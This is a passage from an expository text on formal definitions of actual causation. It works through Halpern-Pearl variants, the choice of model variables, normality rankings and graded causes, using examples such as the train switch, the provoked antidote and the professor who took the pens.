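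*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to assign responsibility among agents whose actions have uncertain results. An agent's responsibility is the average difference it makes by joining a group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. The calculation assumes that agents who have not yet joined do whatever they can to prevent the harm.

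In the case of the safe, the manager makes the difference by joining unless all three clerks have already joined, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so the manager's share is 3/4. A clerk makes the difference only if the other two clerks have joined and the manager has not. This happens in one order out of twelve, so each clerk's share is 1/12. The shares add up to one, so a court could use them to divide a bill for damages among the four. It could not use their degrees of responsibility, which were 1/2 each and add up to two.

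## An engineer switches a train to another track

An engineer stands by a railway switch as a train approaches. She flips the switch, and the train goes down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives just as it would have without her. Most people would say she did not cause it to arrive.

This case comes from Ned Hall and can be modeled in at least three ways. All three models correctly imply that the train would have arrived even if the engineer hadn't flipped the switch. But under the modified definition, flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival in only one model.

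### One variable for the track

The simplest model has three variables. F is 1 if the engineer flips the switch, T is 1 if the train takes the right-hand track and 0 if it takes the left, and A is 1 if the train arrives. T = F, and A is 1 whatever T is.

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) objects that this model makes little sense because its equation for A is a constant. Nothing in the model could stop the train, so nothing could be a cause of its arrival. The model correctly implies that the flip is not a cause, but it would imply the same about anything else.

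Beckers repairs the model by giving T a third value, 2, for a train that goes down neither track, perhaps because it has broken down. The train now arrives unless T is 2.

| | F | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F ← 0, T ← 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T ← 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Without the flip, the train arrives by the left-hand track, and holding T at its actual value doesn't change that. The flip is not part of a joint cause either, because any group of events whose change stops the train must include T = 1, which passes the test alone.

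### Blocked tracks

The second model replaces T with LB, which is 1 if something blocks the left-hand track, and RB, which is 1 if something blocks the right-hand track. The train arrives if the track it takes is clear. In the actual context, both tracks are clear.

| | F | LB | RB | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LB ← 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
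| F ← 0, LB ← 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The original and updated definitions allow us to suppose that the left-hand track was blocked. The train would then have needed the flip to arrive, so the flip is a cause of its arrival. The flip is not a cause under the modified definition, because the tracks stay clear whatever the engineer does.

But the last row shows that the flip and the clear left-hand track are a joint cause of the arrival. Halpern says only that the flip is not a cause. If we read the everyday "cause" as "part of a cause", as he suggests elsewhere, then the engineer caused the arrival by sending the train away from a clear track.

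Under the modified definition, the flip also isn't a cause by itself when both tracks are blocked and the train doesn't arrive. Schumacher used this version against the older definitions, under which the flip causes the failure because we may suppose that the left-hand track was clear. Halpern calls it a "non-problem" for the modified definition, since the train wouldn't have arrived without the flip either. But the flip and the blocked left-hand track are again a joint cause, because the train would have arrived if the engineer had left the switch alone and that track had been clear.

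### Went left, went right

In Hall's own model, LT means that the train took the left-hand track and RT means that it took the right-hand track. The equations are RT = F, LT = 1 − F and A = max(LT, RT).

| | F | LT | RT | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F ← 0, LT ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The train did not go left, so we may hold LT at 0. If we then remove the flip, the train goes down neither track and doesn't arrive, so the flip is now a cause by itself.

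Anyone who finds this absurd can compare it with the bottle example. Suppose we treat Billy's throw as given and leave it out of the model. Suzy's rock then hits if she throws, Billy's hits if hers doesn't, and the bottle shatters if either hits. The train example has the same pattern, with the flip in place of Suzy's throw and LT in place of Billy's hit. We hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit in the bottle example, and that the train did not go left in the train example.

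The third model contains little more information than Beckers's. His variable T also records whether the train is on the left track, the right track or neither. But T is a single variable, so we can't change whether the train went right while holding fixed that it did not go left. Splitting T into two variables makes that possible, just as splitting the machine's vote total into two variables turned each vote into a cause.

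### When a cause of a cause is not a cause

If causation is transitive, a cause of a cause of an event is also a cause of that event. Defining causation by chains, as Lewis does, guarantees this, but the modified definition does not, as the example of the patient with two doctors showed.

In Beckers's repaired model, the flip is a but-for cause of the train being on the right-hand track, and the train being on that track is a but-for cause of its arrival. Yet the flip is not a cause of the arrival, because the two links rely on different alternatives. Without the flip, the train would have been on the left-hand track, but it would fail to arrive only if it were on neither track.

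Beckers compares the train with a well-known case in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life. In the boulder case, both causal links rely on the same alternative, that he doesn't duck. They don't combine to make the boulder a cause of his survival because the boulder also affects his survival by a second route. Without the boulder, he would not have needed to duck.

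In a chain of two but-for causes, the first event is a but-for cause of the outcome if removing it gives the middle variable a value that prevents the outcome, and if it affects the outcome only through that variable. *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (Halpern 2016) gives natural conditions under which causation defined by equations is transitive. According to Beckers, philosophers now broadly accept that causation isn't always transitive.

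Whether causation is transitive in the train example depends on the model. In Hall's version, flipping the switch causes the train to go right, going right causes it to arrive, and flipping the switch causes it to arrive, so causation is transitive here.

### Five votes on a ranch

Variables are more useful in the ranch vote described earlier. The round-up won despite three votes for the campfire because a₁ and a₂ agreed on it. If a₂ had changed sides, only a₁ would have voted for the round-up, but it would still have won.

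Halpern says that under the modified definition only a₁'s vote is a cause in the simple model, while Beckers says that every vote is. They agree on the calculation, which gives a₁'s vote and three joint causes, each made up of a₂'s vote and one of the three votes against the round-up. Halpern counts only whole causes here, but Beckers follows Halpern's later suggestion to count their parts as causes too.

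Both of them share the intuition that a₁ and a₂ caused the round-up and the other three did not, but neither count matches it. The table shows Halpern's repair, in which the variables R1 to R3 represent the three rules.

| | R1 (a₁ and a₂ agree) | R2 (a₁ is alone) | R3 (majority) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | round-up | not in force | campfire | round-up |
| a₂ changes | not in force | round-up | campfire | round-up |
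| a₂ changes, R2 held fixed | not in force | not in force | campfire | campfire |
| a₃ changes | round-up | not in force | round-up | round-up |

The third row shows that a₂'s vote is a cause by itself. The three votes against the round-up, by a₃, a₄ and a₅, are not part of any cause, even a joint one, because changing the result requires changing a₁'s vote, a₂'s vote or R1, and each of these is a cause by itself.

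But Halpern also shows that one can describe the same voting rule differently. On this description, there is a round-up in either of two cases:

- a₁ votes for it, unless a₂ votes against and exactly one of the other three votes in favour.
- a₁ votes against it, a₂ votes for it, and exactly two of the other three vote in favour.

This gives the same result as the original rule for all 32 combinations of votes. Halpern finds it not so unreasonable to call all five votes causes on this description, and the updated definition counts them all as causes. Under the modified definition, adding variables for these two cases doesn't change the verdicts from the simple model, so a₂ and the three opponents are still only parts of causes. Whether the opponents helped bring about the round-up therefore depends on how the ranch reaches its decisions, which we can't learn from a list of votes and results.

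Beckers thinks a better definition could do without the extra variables. He proposes that an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that guarantees the outcome whatever else happens, and the set loses that guarantee when the event changes. The votes of a₁ and a₂ form such a set, and he says they are the only causes on his definition. However, a₁'s vote and the three votes against the round-up also guarantee the outcome. If a₂ votes in favour, a₁ and a₂ agree, and if a₂ votes against, a₁ is the only one in favour. The guarantee disappears if a₃'s vote changes. The opponents' votes are therefore also causes on the definition as Beckers states it.

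### What happens when we add variables

If verdicts change when we add variables, they might keep changing as we learn more. Halpern studies additions that preserve the old model's content, which he calls conservative extensions. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it has the same contexts and all the old variables, and each old variable still responds in the same way to any setting of the other old variables. He proves that a conservative extension preserves the truth value of every statement about the old variables, including statements about what would happen if we intervened on them.

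A single event that is a cause under the modified definition therefore remains one in every conservative extension, because the old witness still works. A joint cause may not remain one. The two throws at the bottle were a joint cause in the three-variable model, but when we added the variables for whose rock hit, Suzy's throw became a cause by itself and Billy's was no longer part of a cause.

Adding a variable to a model can easily turn an event that is not a cause into one. Suppose A = 1 and B = 1 both happened, and A does not depend on B. We can add a variable N, which is 1 if A is 0 and 0 otherwise, and make B 0 when A and N are both 0, leaving B's equation otherwise unchanged. N's equation rules out that combination, so the extension is conservative. But N is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0 and change A to 0, B becomes 0. A = 1 is now a cause of B = 1, and no further conservative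 extension can undo this.

Hall's "went left" variable works the same way. If we add LT and RT to the model with blocked tracks, every statement about the switch, the blockages and the arrival stays as it was, but the flip becomes a cause.

Under the updated definition, adding variables to a model can change a verdict back and forth forever. Halpern starts with two unrelated events, A = 1 and B = 1. He adds a variable X, which is actually 1, and lets B fail if A and X are both 0. The definition allows us to suppose that X is 0, and B then depends on A, so A becomes a cause of B. He then adds Y, which copies X, and changes the equation so that B fails if A, X and Y are all 0, or if A is 1 and X and Y differ. To make B depend on A, we now have to suppose that X and Y are both 0. But the updated sufficiency clause also requires B to occur when A is 1 and we suppose only that Y is 0. X is then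 still 1, so B fails and A is no longer a cause. Adding another pair of variables repeats the cycle.

Halpern finds this "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice. A child may think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle and later learn that the rock has to hit it, but few further discoveries of this kind are likely to matter.

He also proves that verdicts are more stable if we rank situations by how normal they are and accept only witnesses at least as normal as what actually happened. The proof assumes that a situation fails this standard whenever a new variable departs from its equation. Adding variables then can't make a single event a cause if it wasn't one before. A joint cause can still appear, but no verdict can go from yes to no and back to yes.

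Halpern proves this for the updated definition and admits that the assumption is strong. For single events, the same reasoning carries over to the modified definition, where it would rule out both the trick with N and the repair of the bottle case. It would rule out the repair because every witness for Suzy's throw holds BH at 0 when, by its equation, Billy's rock should hit.

### Advice on choosing variables

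In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) say that the modeller chooses the variables, but once they are chosen, the equations are right or wrong depending on what would really happen under interventions. Different variables can suit different interests. After a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup, and all three could be right.

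Hall gives an abstract example in which a change of variables looks like cheating, and Halpern turns it into a story. Alice finds out which party Betty prefers, David finds out which party Edward prefers, and a clerk records both answers. Both prefer the Democrats. David's report plainly did not cause the clerk's record of Betty's preference. But if we replace Alice's report with a variable for whether the two reports agree, Betty's preference follows from this variable and David's report, so David's report is a cause of Betty's record in the new model.

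Hall calls this kind of result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that the new model suits a different story, in which the clerk is told only that Betty and Edward have the same preference and needs David's report to work out Betty's. Intervening to change David's report would have changed Betty's record in that story, but not in the original. Anyone who uses the new model for the original story has made a factual mistake, which an opponent in court could expose.

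Halpern and Hitchcock add several rules of thumb about variables:

- *Range.* A major and a sergeant both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the higher rank. If each officer can only give that order or stay silent, the model can't represent conflicting orders. It needs a third value for some other order.
- *Logical independence.* Two variables should not stand for "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly", because nobody can intervene to make the second true and the first false.
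- *Exclusive values.* The values of one variable should rule each other out. A single variable for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's or Billy's, can't represent both rocks hitting or neither.
- *Time.* A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes he will start one. With one variable for "there is a fire", he goes only if there is no fire, and there is a fire only if he goes, so the equations have no solution. Separate variables for May and June solve this.

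The first rule affects the verdict under the modified definition. If the officers can only order a march or stay silent, their two orders are a joint cause of the march. With the third value, the major's order is a but-for cause because he could have ordered something else, and the sergeant's order is not part of any cause. According to Beckers, most people share that judgement.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest deciding how many variables to include by checking whether they add new paths. A variable for a small brush fire between the match and the forest fire adds only a step to an existing path and should not matter. The variables for whose rock hit the bottle matter because they add a path by which Suzy's throw keeps Billy's rock from hitting it. There is good reason to trust a verdict that stays the same as the model grows more detailed.

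### Can a modeller get any answer?

A modeller can't remove a but-for cause by adding variables conservatively, and can't rely on false equations if someone can check them. But the trick with N makes almost anything a cause, so the objection is serious unless the advice on variables rules such tricks out. Rosenberg and Glymour expect a theory of causation to give unambiguous answers in the cases it is meant to treat.

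The advice does rule out N, which only restates that A didn't happen. Halpern similarly says that adding a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it. The variables for the ranch's rules can meet this standard, since whoever counts the votes might overlook a rule, but "match only" in the forest fire can't if it just means that there was a match and no lightning.

The train example is harder to exclude. Halpern and Hitchcock object to using "went left" and "went right" together because the train can't be on both tracks at once, and they recommend the variables for blocked tracks instead. But the witness that makes the engineer's action a cause has the train on neither track, which could happen if it broke down.

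A modeller can also avoid their objection by dropping the variable "went right". The train then arrives if the engineer flips the switch or the train goes left, so A = max(F, LT). Every combination of F and LT is physically possible, because a switch can jam and a train can stall. This model's statements about the arrival are as true as those in Hall's model, and the flip is still a cause.

Halpern also replies that a train failing to go left when the switch sends it left is less normal than what actually happened. But Billy's accurately thrown rock failing to hit an intact bottle is hardly more normal than that.

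## A bodyguard whose antidote provokes the poisoning

A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, the antidote neutralises it, and the victim survives. But the assassin poisoned the coffee only because the antidote was already in it, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the victim would still have survived.

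Most people, though by no means all, say that the antidote did not cause the victim's survival, but it is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Halpern accepts that the modified definition by itself arguably gives the wrong answer. The case comes from Hitchcock, who named it "counterexample to Hitchcock" because his own single-path rule also gives the wrong answer.

The variables are the same as for the needless antidote: AN for the antidote, PO for the poison and VS for the victim's survival. The victim again survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so VS = max(1 − PO, AN). A new equation, PO = AN, represents the assassin's policy.

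| | AN | PO | VS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AN ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AN ← 0, PO ← 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is the but-for test, which gives the answer most people want. But there was poison in the coffee, so the modified definition lets us hold PO at 1. If we then take away the antidote, the victim dies. The antidote is therefore a cause of his survival under the modified definition, with witness ({PO}, 1, 0).

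### A danger that the antidote created

People reject this verdict because the antidote only removed a danger that it had brought about. Holding PO at 1 treats the poison as if it would have been in the coffee anyway, even though the bodyguard provoked the poisoning.

Yet we got the right answer about Suzy in the same way, by holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, although her throw kept it from hitting. An assassin with a backup shows how close the two kinds of case are. Suppose the backup poisons the drink if the assassin doesn't, and the victim dies if either one poisons it. If A stands for the assassin's act, B for the backup's and D for the death, the equations are B = 1 − A and D = max(A, B). If we replace PO in the bodyguard's story with NP, for "no poison", its equations become NP = 1 − AN and VS = max(AN, NP), which have exactly the same form. Any definition that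 uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore count both the assassin and the bodyguard as causes or count neither.

Ned Hall calls cases like the bodyguard's short circuits, because an event both starts a threat to an outcome and stops it. The earlier case of the boulder that makes a hiker duck becomes a short circuit if we add a variable for the boulder reaching the place where he stands. If we hold that variable at 1 and suppose that the boulder never fell, the hiker doesn't duck, the boulder reaches him anyway, and he dies. The boulder therefore now counts as having saved his life.

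### Ranking situations by how normal they are

The equations cannot separate these cases, so the remedy needs information that they don't contain. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) drew on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. Halpern's example is a man who always leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he gets home at 6:10. People blame the traffic, not his failure to leave at 5:20.

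Halpern also found that whether a situation is too far-fetched has to depend on what actually happened, so banning one fixed list of situations would not be enough.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, developed the idea into a procedure:

1. Treat every assignment of values to the endogenous variables as a possible situation, including assignments that break the equations.
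2. Decide which values are typical. A value can be typical because it is common, or because it conforms to a moral rule, a law, a policy or the way a machine or organ is supposed to work. Normally it is also typical for variables to obey their equations.
3. Rank the situations. Write s ≽ s′ if s is at least as normal as s′. If some variables have more typical values in s than in s′, and none has a less typical value, s is more normal. If each situation is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them.
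4. Add a condition to AC2. The situation that results from changing X and holding W fixed must be at least as normal as the actual one.

The ranking affects only which of the situations resulting from an intervention may serve as witnesses. The equations alone still determine what would have happened under that intervention.

For example, a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so each is a but-for cause. A situation with oxygen and no lit match is at least as normal as one with the fire. A situation without oxygen is much less normal, so the new condition rules out the oxygen as a cause. If the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber usually kept free of oxygen, the normality ranking changes and the oxygen can be a cause.

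### The needless antidote and the provoked one

In the earlier story, where the coffee was harmless, the antidote and the assassin's restraint were a joint cause of the victim's survival. Their witness is the situation in which there is poison and no antidote. Suppose that coffee typically contains neither. The witness is then more typical than what happened with respect to the antidote but less typical with respect to the poison, so the two are incomparable and the witness fails the new condition. The antidote is therefore no longer part of a cause. The assassin's restraint isn't either, a result that Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive.

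Some of their readers objected that poisoning drinks is typical of assassins. They replied that it is still morally wrong and is unusual from the victim's point of view.

In the provoked poisoning, the remedy fails if we again say that coffee typically contains neither antidote nor poison. The witness has poison but no antidote, while the actual situation had both. The witness is therefore more normal than the actual situation, and the antidote is still a cause.

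Halpern and Hitchcock say that this ranking contains a subtle mistake. The poison depends on the antidote, so we should rank the ways in which it could depend on it. In their version of the story the poisoner is a second bodyguard who is in on the plot, and the ways run from most to least typical:

- He never adds poison, because he has no bad intentions.
- He adds poison only if the antidote is there, because he wants to stage a rescue.
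- He adds poison whether or not the antidote is there, because he wants to kill.

The actual poisoner is a deceiver, but the witness is a world in which he is a murderer. That world is more typical than the actual one in having no antidote, but less typical in how the poisoner behaves. The two worlds are therefore incomparable in typicality, so the antidote is not a cause.

The verdict is different for the assassin with a backup. In the witness that makes the assassin a cause, neither of them poisons the drink. This also violates an equation, because the backup should have stepped in. But a person who never poisons anyone is more typical than one who stands ready to do it, so the witness is allowed and the assassin is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that both treatments depart from their guideline that obeying the equations is typical. The two verdicts now match intuition, but the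 difference between them depends on a judgement about people's intentions that the modeller has to supply.

### A neighbour who does not water the flowers

A homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. The heat and the omission are both but-for causes. Philosophers who agree about these facts disagree about whether the omission was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock show that each position corresponds to a different normality ranking. In all these rankings, cool weather is at least as normal as what happened, so the heat is a cause.

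| Position on omissions | Philosophers | How normal it would be for the neighbour to water the flowers | The neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are never causes | Beebee, Moore | less normal than what happened | not a cause |
| They are secondary causes | Dowe, Hall | at least as normal as what happened, but less normal than cool weather | a weaker cause than the heat |
| They are always causes | Lewis, Schaffer | about as normal as cool weather | about as good a cause as the heat |
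| It depends on what the person should have done | McGrath | depends on whether she had promised or was expected to do it | a cause only if she was supposed to water them |

McGrath's position explains why we don't blame every neighbour in the street. The position that omissions are never causes is difficult to apply, because it can be hard to tell what counts as an omission. If the hero of an action film survives poison gas by holding her breath, it is unclear whether she did something or merely failed to breathe.

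Jonathan Livengood asked about a neighbour who had agreed to water the flowers but was known to be unreliable. If nobody expected her to do it, her failure was normal in that sense, but it was still a breach of duty. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she is no less to blame, but that people would call her less of a cause and attribute some of the causation to the homeowner who chose her. Somebody has to decide which kind of norm matters more before the ranking gives an answer.

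### A gardener who does

A diligent gardener waters her plants every day, and they live. If she had not watered them, they would have died. But neglecting them would be less normal for her than watering them, so the only witness fails the new condition. Under the rule, her watering did not cause the plants to survive.

The same thing happens whenever people do what they should and things turn out as expected. Every witness is then less normal than what happened, and the outcome may have no cause. One of Halpern and Hitchcock's referees described a dam that holds through abnormally heavy rain and saves a town. Dams typically hold, so the dam's holding would not be a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest letting the dam's typical behaviour depend on the weather, since it would not be strange for a dam to break in such rain. That may make the dam's holding a cause, but it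 doesn't help in the gardener's case, where conditions were not unusual.

Halpern handles the gardener case by comparing causes with each other instead of with a fixed standard. A witness for a cause is best if no other witness for that cause is more normal, and we grade causes by how normal their best witnesses are. The plants would also have died without nutrients in the soil or without sunlight. It is abnormal for a gardener to forget her plants, but more abnormal for the sun not to shine, so her watering is the best cause of their survival.

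### Grading causes by their best witnesses

Grading also fits a legal distinction. Anne negligently spills petrol, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause if Bob was merely careless, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously.

Halpern and Hitchcock rank carelessness like Bob's as the least abnormal of the three faults, followed by Anne's negligence and then malice. The witness for Anne removes her fault and keeps Bob's, while the witness for Bob removes his and keeps hers. If Bob is careless, the witness for Anne is more normal, so she is the better cause. If he is malicious, the witness for Bob is more normal, so he is the better cause. Anne's status thus depends on Bob's state of mind, as it does in law. But in law she is not a cause of the malicious fire, whereas under grading she is still a cause, though a lesser one.

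Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of remote consequences fits the modified definition less well. In *Regina v. Faulkner*, an 1877 Irish case, a lit match aboard a ship set fire to a cask of rum. The ship burned, its insurer lost a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the court held that lighting the match was not a legal cause of his death. They analyse the case with the 2005 version and find that the insurer's loss is a better cause than the match. To test whether the loss was a cause, that version lets us suppose that there was no match, rum or insurance. The situation is then fairly normal, and only the executive's mental instability is unusual.

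The modified definition doesn't allow those suppositions. To test the loss, we have to delete it while leaving the match, the rum, the burning ship and the insurance policy in place, which breaks an equation. If we remove the match instead, everything else follows normally. The match therefore has the better witness and becomes the better cause, which is the reverse of what the court held. The normality condition applies to the modified definition without change, as Halpern says, but not every result obtained with it carries over.

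### A fighter pilot who protects a bomber

In double prevention, as in omission, a cause has no physical contact with its effect. One event prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that was about to shoot down a bomber. The bomber flies on and destroys its target. Nothing passed from the fighter's guns to the target, and some people hesitate to say that the fighter pilot caused its destruction.

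Let E stand for the fighter pilot's shot, I for the enemy plane bringing down the bomber, and T for the destruction of the target. Then I = 1 − E and T = 1 − I. Without the shot, the enemy plane brings down the bomber and the target survives, so the shot is a but-for cause and therefore a cause under every version of the definition. The chain can run through an attack that never succeeded because the definition is stated only in terms of what depends on what.

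The normality condition could still exclude the shot if the modeller thought a lost bomber less normal than a successful raid. Grading would keep the shot as a cause and compare it with other causes.

This story has the same structure as the provoked poisoning if the enemy plane took off only because it saw the fighter. If the fighter had stayed home, the bomber would have reached its target unopposed. The fighter pilot is still a cause under the modified definition, because we can hold the enemy's attack fixed and remove the fighter. Most people who credit the pilot in the original story would presumably hesitate to do so here, because the fighter drew the attack that it then stopped.

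### Does normality undo the verdict on Suzy?

Rosenberg and Glymour object that adding normality makes the modified definition fail on the case it had handled best. In the witness for Suzy's throw, Billy's accurate rock fails to hit an intact bottle. If that is less normal than what happened, her throw fails the new condition. The two throws then become a joint cause, because Suzy's throw no longer qualifies on its own and so no longer rules out the pair.

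Halpern raised this problem himself in *Actual Causality* and called the result inappropriate. He replied that the witness "does not seem so abnormal", even if it is abnormal for Billy to miss when everyone presumes he is accurate. Rosenberg and Glymour compare this reply to arguing that something is true because one needs it to be true.

They have a point, because Halpern judges the provoked poisoning by the opposite standard. He calls that witness abnormal because the assassin acts against the policy described in the story. In Suzy's witness, Billy's rock also behaves contrary to the story. If breaking an equation disqualifies a witness, neither the bodyguard nor Suzy is a cause; otherwise, both may be.

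Rosenberg and Glymour argue that grading doesn't solve the problem either, because the most normal witness is the one in which neither child throws, and that witness makes the pair of throws a cause. This objection is weaker, since it depends on including the pair among the causes to be graded. If we first find the causes with the plain definition and only then grade them, the minimality clause AC3 excludes the pair before the grading starts, and Suzy's throw remains a cause. But grading this way cannot rule out the provoked antidote as a cause. It is the only cause of the victim's survival in its model, apart from the survival itself, so no other cause can be ranked above it.

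Halpern's next proposal compares sets of situations by the most normal situation in each. To test Suzy's throw, we consider every situation in which she doesn't throw, Billy's rock doesn't hit and the bottle stays intact. These include the ordinary situation in which neither child throws. This proposal does distinguish Suzy from the bodyguard, because Billy's rock can fail to hit for an ordinary reason, that he never threw it, while coffee with poison and no antidote requires somebody who means to kill.

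The proposal works only if it is normal enough for Billy not to throw. Rosenberg and Glymour say that it gives the right verdict about Suzy only if Billy probably wouldn't throw or is a bad shot, and making him a bad shot would remove the example's difficulty. Halpern extends his argument even to a machine that throws rocks in Billy's place. He says that it may be unlikely, but not all that abnormal, for the machine to miss or not throw. Rosenberg and Glymour ask how unlikely an event has to be before it counts as abnormal, and Halpern gives no threshold.

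### Two people and one light

Another case led Halpern to change the measure again. Two people, A and B, each control a switch, and a bulb lights only if the switches match. A sets hers to the left or the right. B wants the light on, so he looks at her setting and copies it. Halpern's intuition is that B's action caused the light to come on and A's did not, since B would have matched whatever A did.

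A and B also stand for the positions of the switches, where 1 is the position that A actually chose and 0 is the other. C is 1 if the bulb is lit.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0, B ← 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B's action is a but-for cause. A's action is a cause under the modified definition because we can hold B's switch where it was and move A's. As with the bodyguard, we hold fixed another person's response to an action and then suppose the action didn't happen.

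Normality doesn't help at first. In both witnesses, B fails to match A, which is equally odd whether A or B moved, and left is no more normal than right. Comparing sets of situations gives the same tie.

Halpern therefore proposed measuring the change in normality between the actual situation and the witness. B departs from his usual behaviour in both witnesses. A does what she actually did in B's witness, but does something different in her own. B's witness involves the smaller change, so B is the better cause.

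Rosenberg and Glymour object that this reverses the idea behind the modified definition. Each variable we hold at its actual value now counts as another intervention, so a witness ranks lower the more facts it preserves by intervention. On their count, showing that Suzy's throw was a cause takes two interventions, one to stop her and one to keep Billy's rock from hitting. Stopping both children also takes two, so Suzy's throw alone ranks no higher than the two throws together. The count also doesn't distinguish the match from the oxygen, since removing either takes one intervention. For that we would have to bring back the judgement that air without oxygen is strange, and Halpern does not say how to weigh that judgement against the number of interventions.

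The light bulb example had already appeared in the literature as Michael McDermott's "Shock C" (1995). In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Fischer takes it as evidence that no single definition is adequate, and distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing causes. Contributing causes are the widest group, and include events whose effect shows up only if we suppose that other things had been different.

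### Who took the last pens?

The appeal to normality also rests on experiments. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) gave participants a story about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own but often take them too. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to take an important message and there are no pens left.

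Each participant rated one statement, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose later repeated the experiment on a different scale and added a version in which professors could take pens too. Halpern and Hitchcock report these averages:

| Experiment | Scale (midpoint) | Professor Smith caused the problem | The assistant caused the problem |
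|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professors not allowed | −3 to +3 (0) | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professors not allowed | 1 to 7 (4) | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professors allowed | 1 to 7 (4) | 3.0 | 3.53 |

Both experiments found a gap between ratings of the professor and the assistant, and the gap in the second was statistically significant. Knobe and Fraser's participants clearly agreed that the professor caused the problem, but participants in the repeat were almost exactly neutral on average. Halpern and Hitchcock give no sample sizes, so readers can't tell from their figures how precise the averages are.

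The assistant's rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53 when the professor was also allowed to take a pen, although her own action had not changed. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that people compare candidates, so that a worse rival makes someone seem less of a cause. Their grading predicts this pattern. The receptionist would have had a pen if either person had not taken one, so both acts are but-for causes. But when only the assistant is allowed to take pens, it is more normal for the professor to leave them alone than for the assistant to do so, which gives the professor the better witness.

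These participants judged events that had already happened. Most earlier studies had used written stories about the past, so Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, extended the research to judgements made before the events happened.

The order of events can also affect people's judgements, as Thanawala and Erb (2024) found in cases of double prevention. They concluded that people in these cases think of a cause as something that produces its effect, not merely as something the effect depends on. *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* suggests instead that people may find it easier to imagine recent events turning out differently, and so give them more weight. With that assumption, a model based on imagined alternatives reproduced the direction of every order effect that Thanawala and Erb had found. The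 data can therefore be explained without assuming that people have two concepts of causation, though a model that fits known results is weaker evidence than one that predicts new ones.

### Judgements about causes and causes themselves

None of these experiments varied what depended on what. In the office case, there would have been no problem if either person had left the pens alone, whatever the department's policy. The policy did change how willing people were to say that someone "caused the problem". They may have meant that he was a more important cause or that he was at fault, and we can't tell which from ratings of a single statement.

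Many philosophers would say that the ratings concern only which causes people choose to mention. Lewis called the habit of singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about its principles. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions. On this view, the oxygen is as much a cause of the fire as the match, and normality only explains why people don't mention the oxygen.

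Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their account makes actual causation vague, partly subjective, and dependent on values and context. They regard the equations as objective once we have chosen suitable variables. They see actual causation as a more specialised notion that we use after the event to assign responsibility, so they see no reason to exclude norms from it. They cite a proposal by Hitchcock and Knobe that judgements of actual causation help us decide what to correct. In the office example, the obvious correction is to stop the professors from taking pens.

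They point out that this defence works only if we can identify the norm before we know who caused what. A department can forbid professors to take pens, but if its only rule were "don't cause problems", we could not tell who had broken it without first working out by other means who caused the problem.

It also makes the definition's purpose matter. Ranking by norms is a reasonable way to predict whom people will name as the cause of a pen shortage. But a mechanic who wants to know which part stopped a machine needs to know which replacement would make it run again, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone was allowed to touch the part.

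## A gang leader and an obedient gunman

A gang leader orders a gunman to join him in killing an enemy. They fire at the same moment, and the enemy dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. The gunman is obedient and fires if and only if the leader does. Under the modified definition, the leader's shot caused the death, while the gunman's shot was not part of a cause.

Rosenberg and Glymour begin their argument against Halpern with this example, and they found no earlier discussion of its structure. Let GS stand for the leader's shot, HS for the gunman's shot and ED for the enemy's death. The equations are HS = GS and ED = max(GS, HS).

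| | GS (leader) | HS (gunman) | ED (death) |
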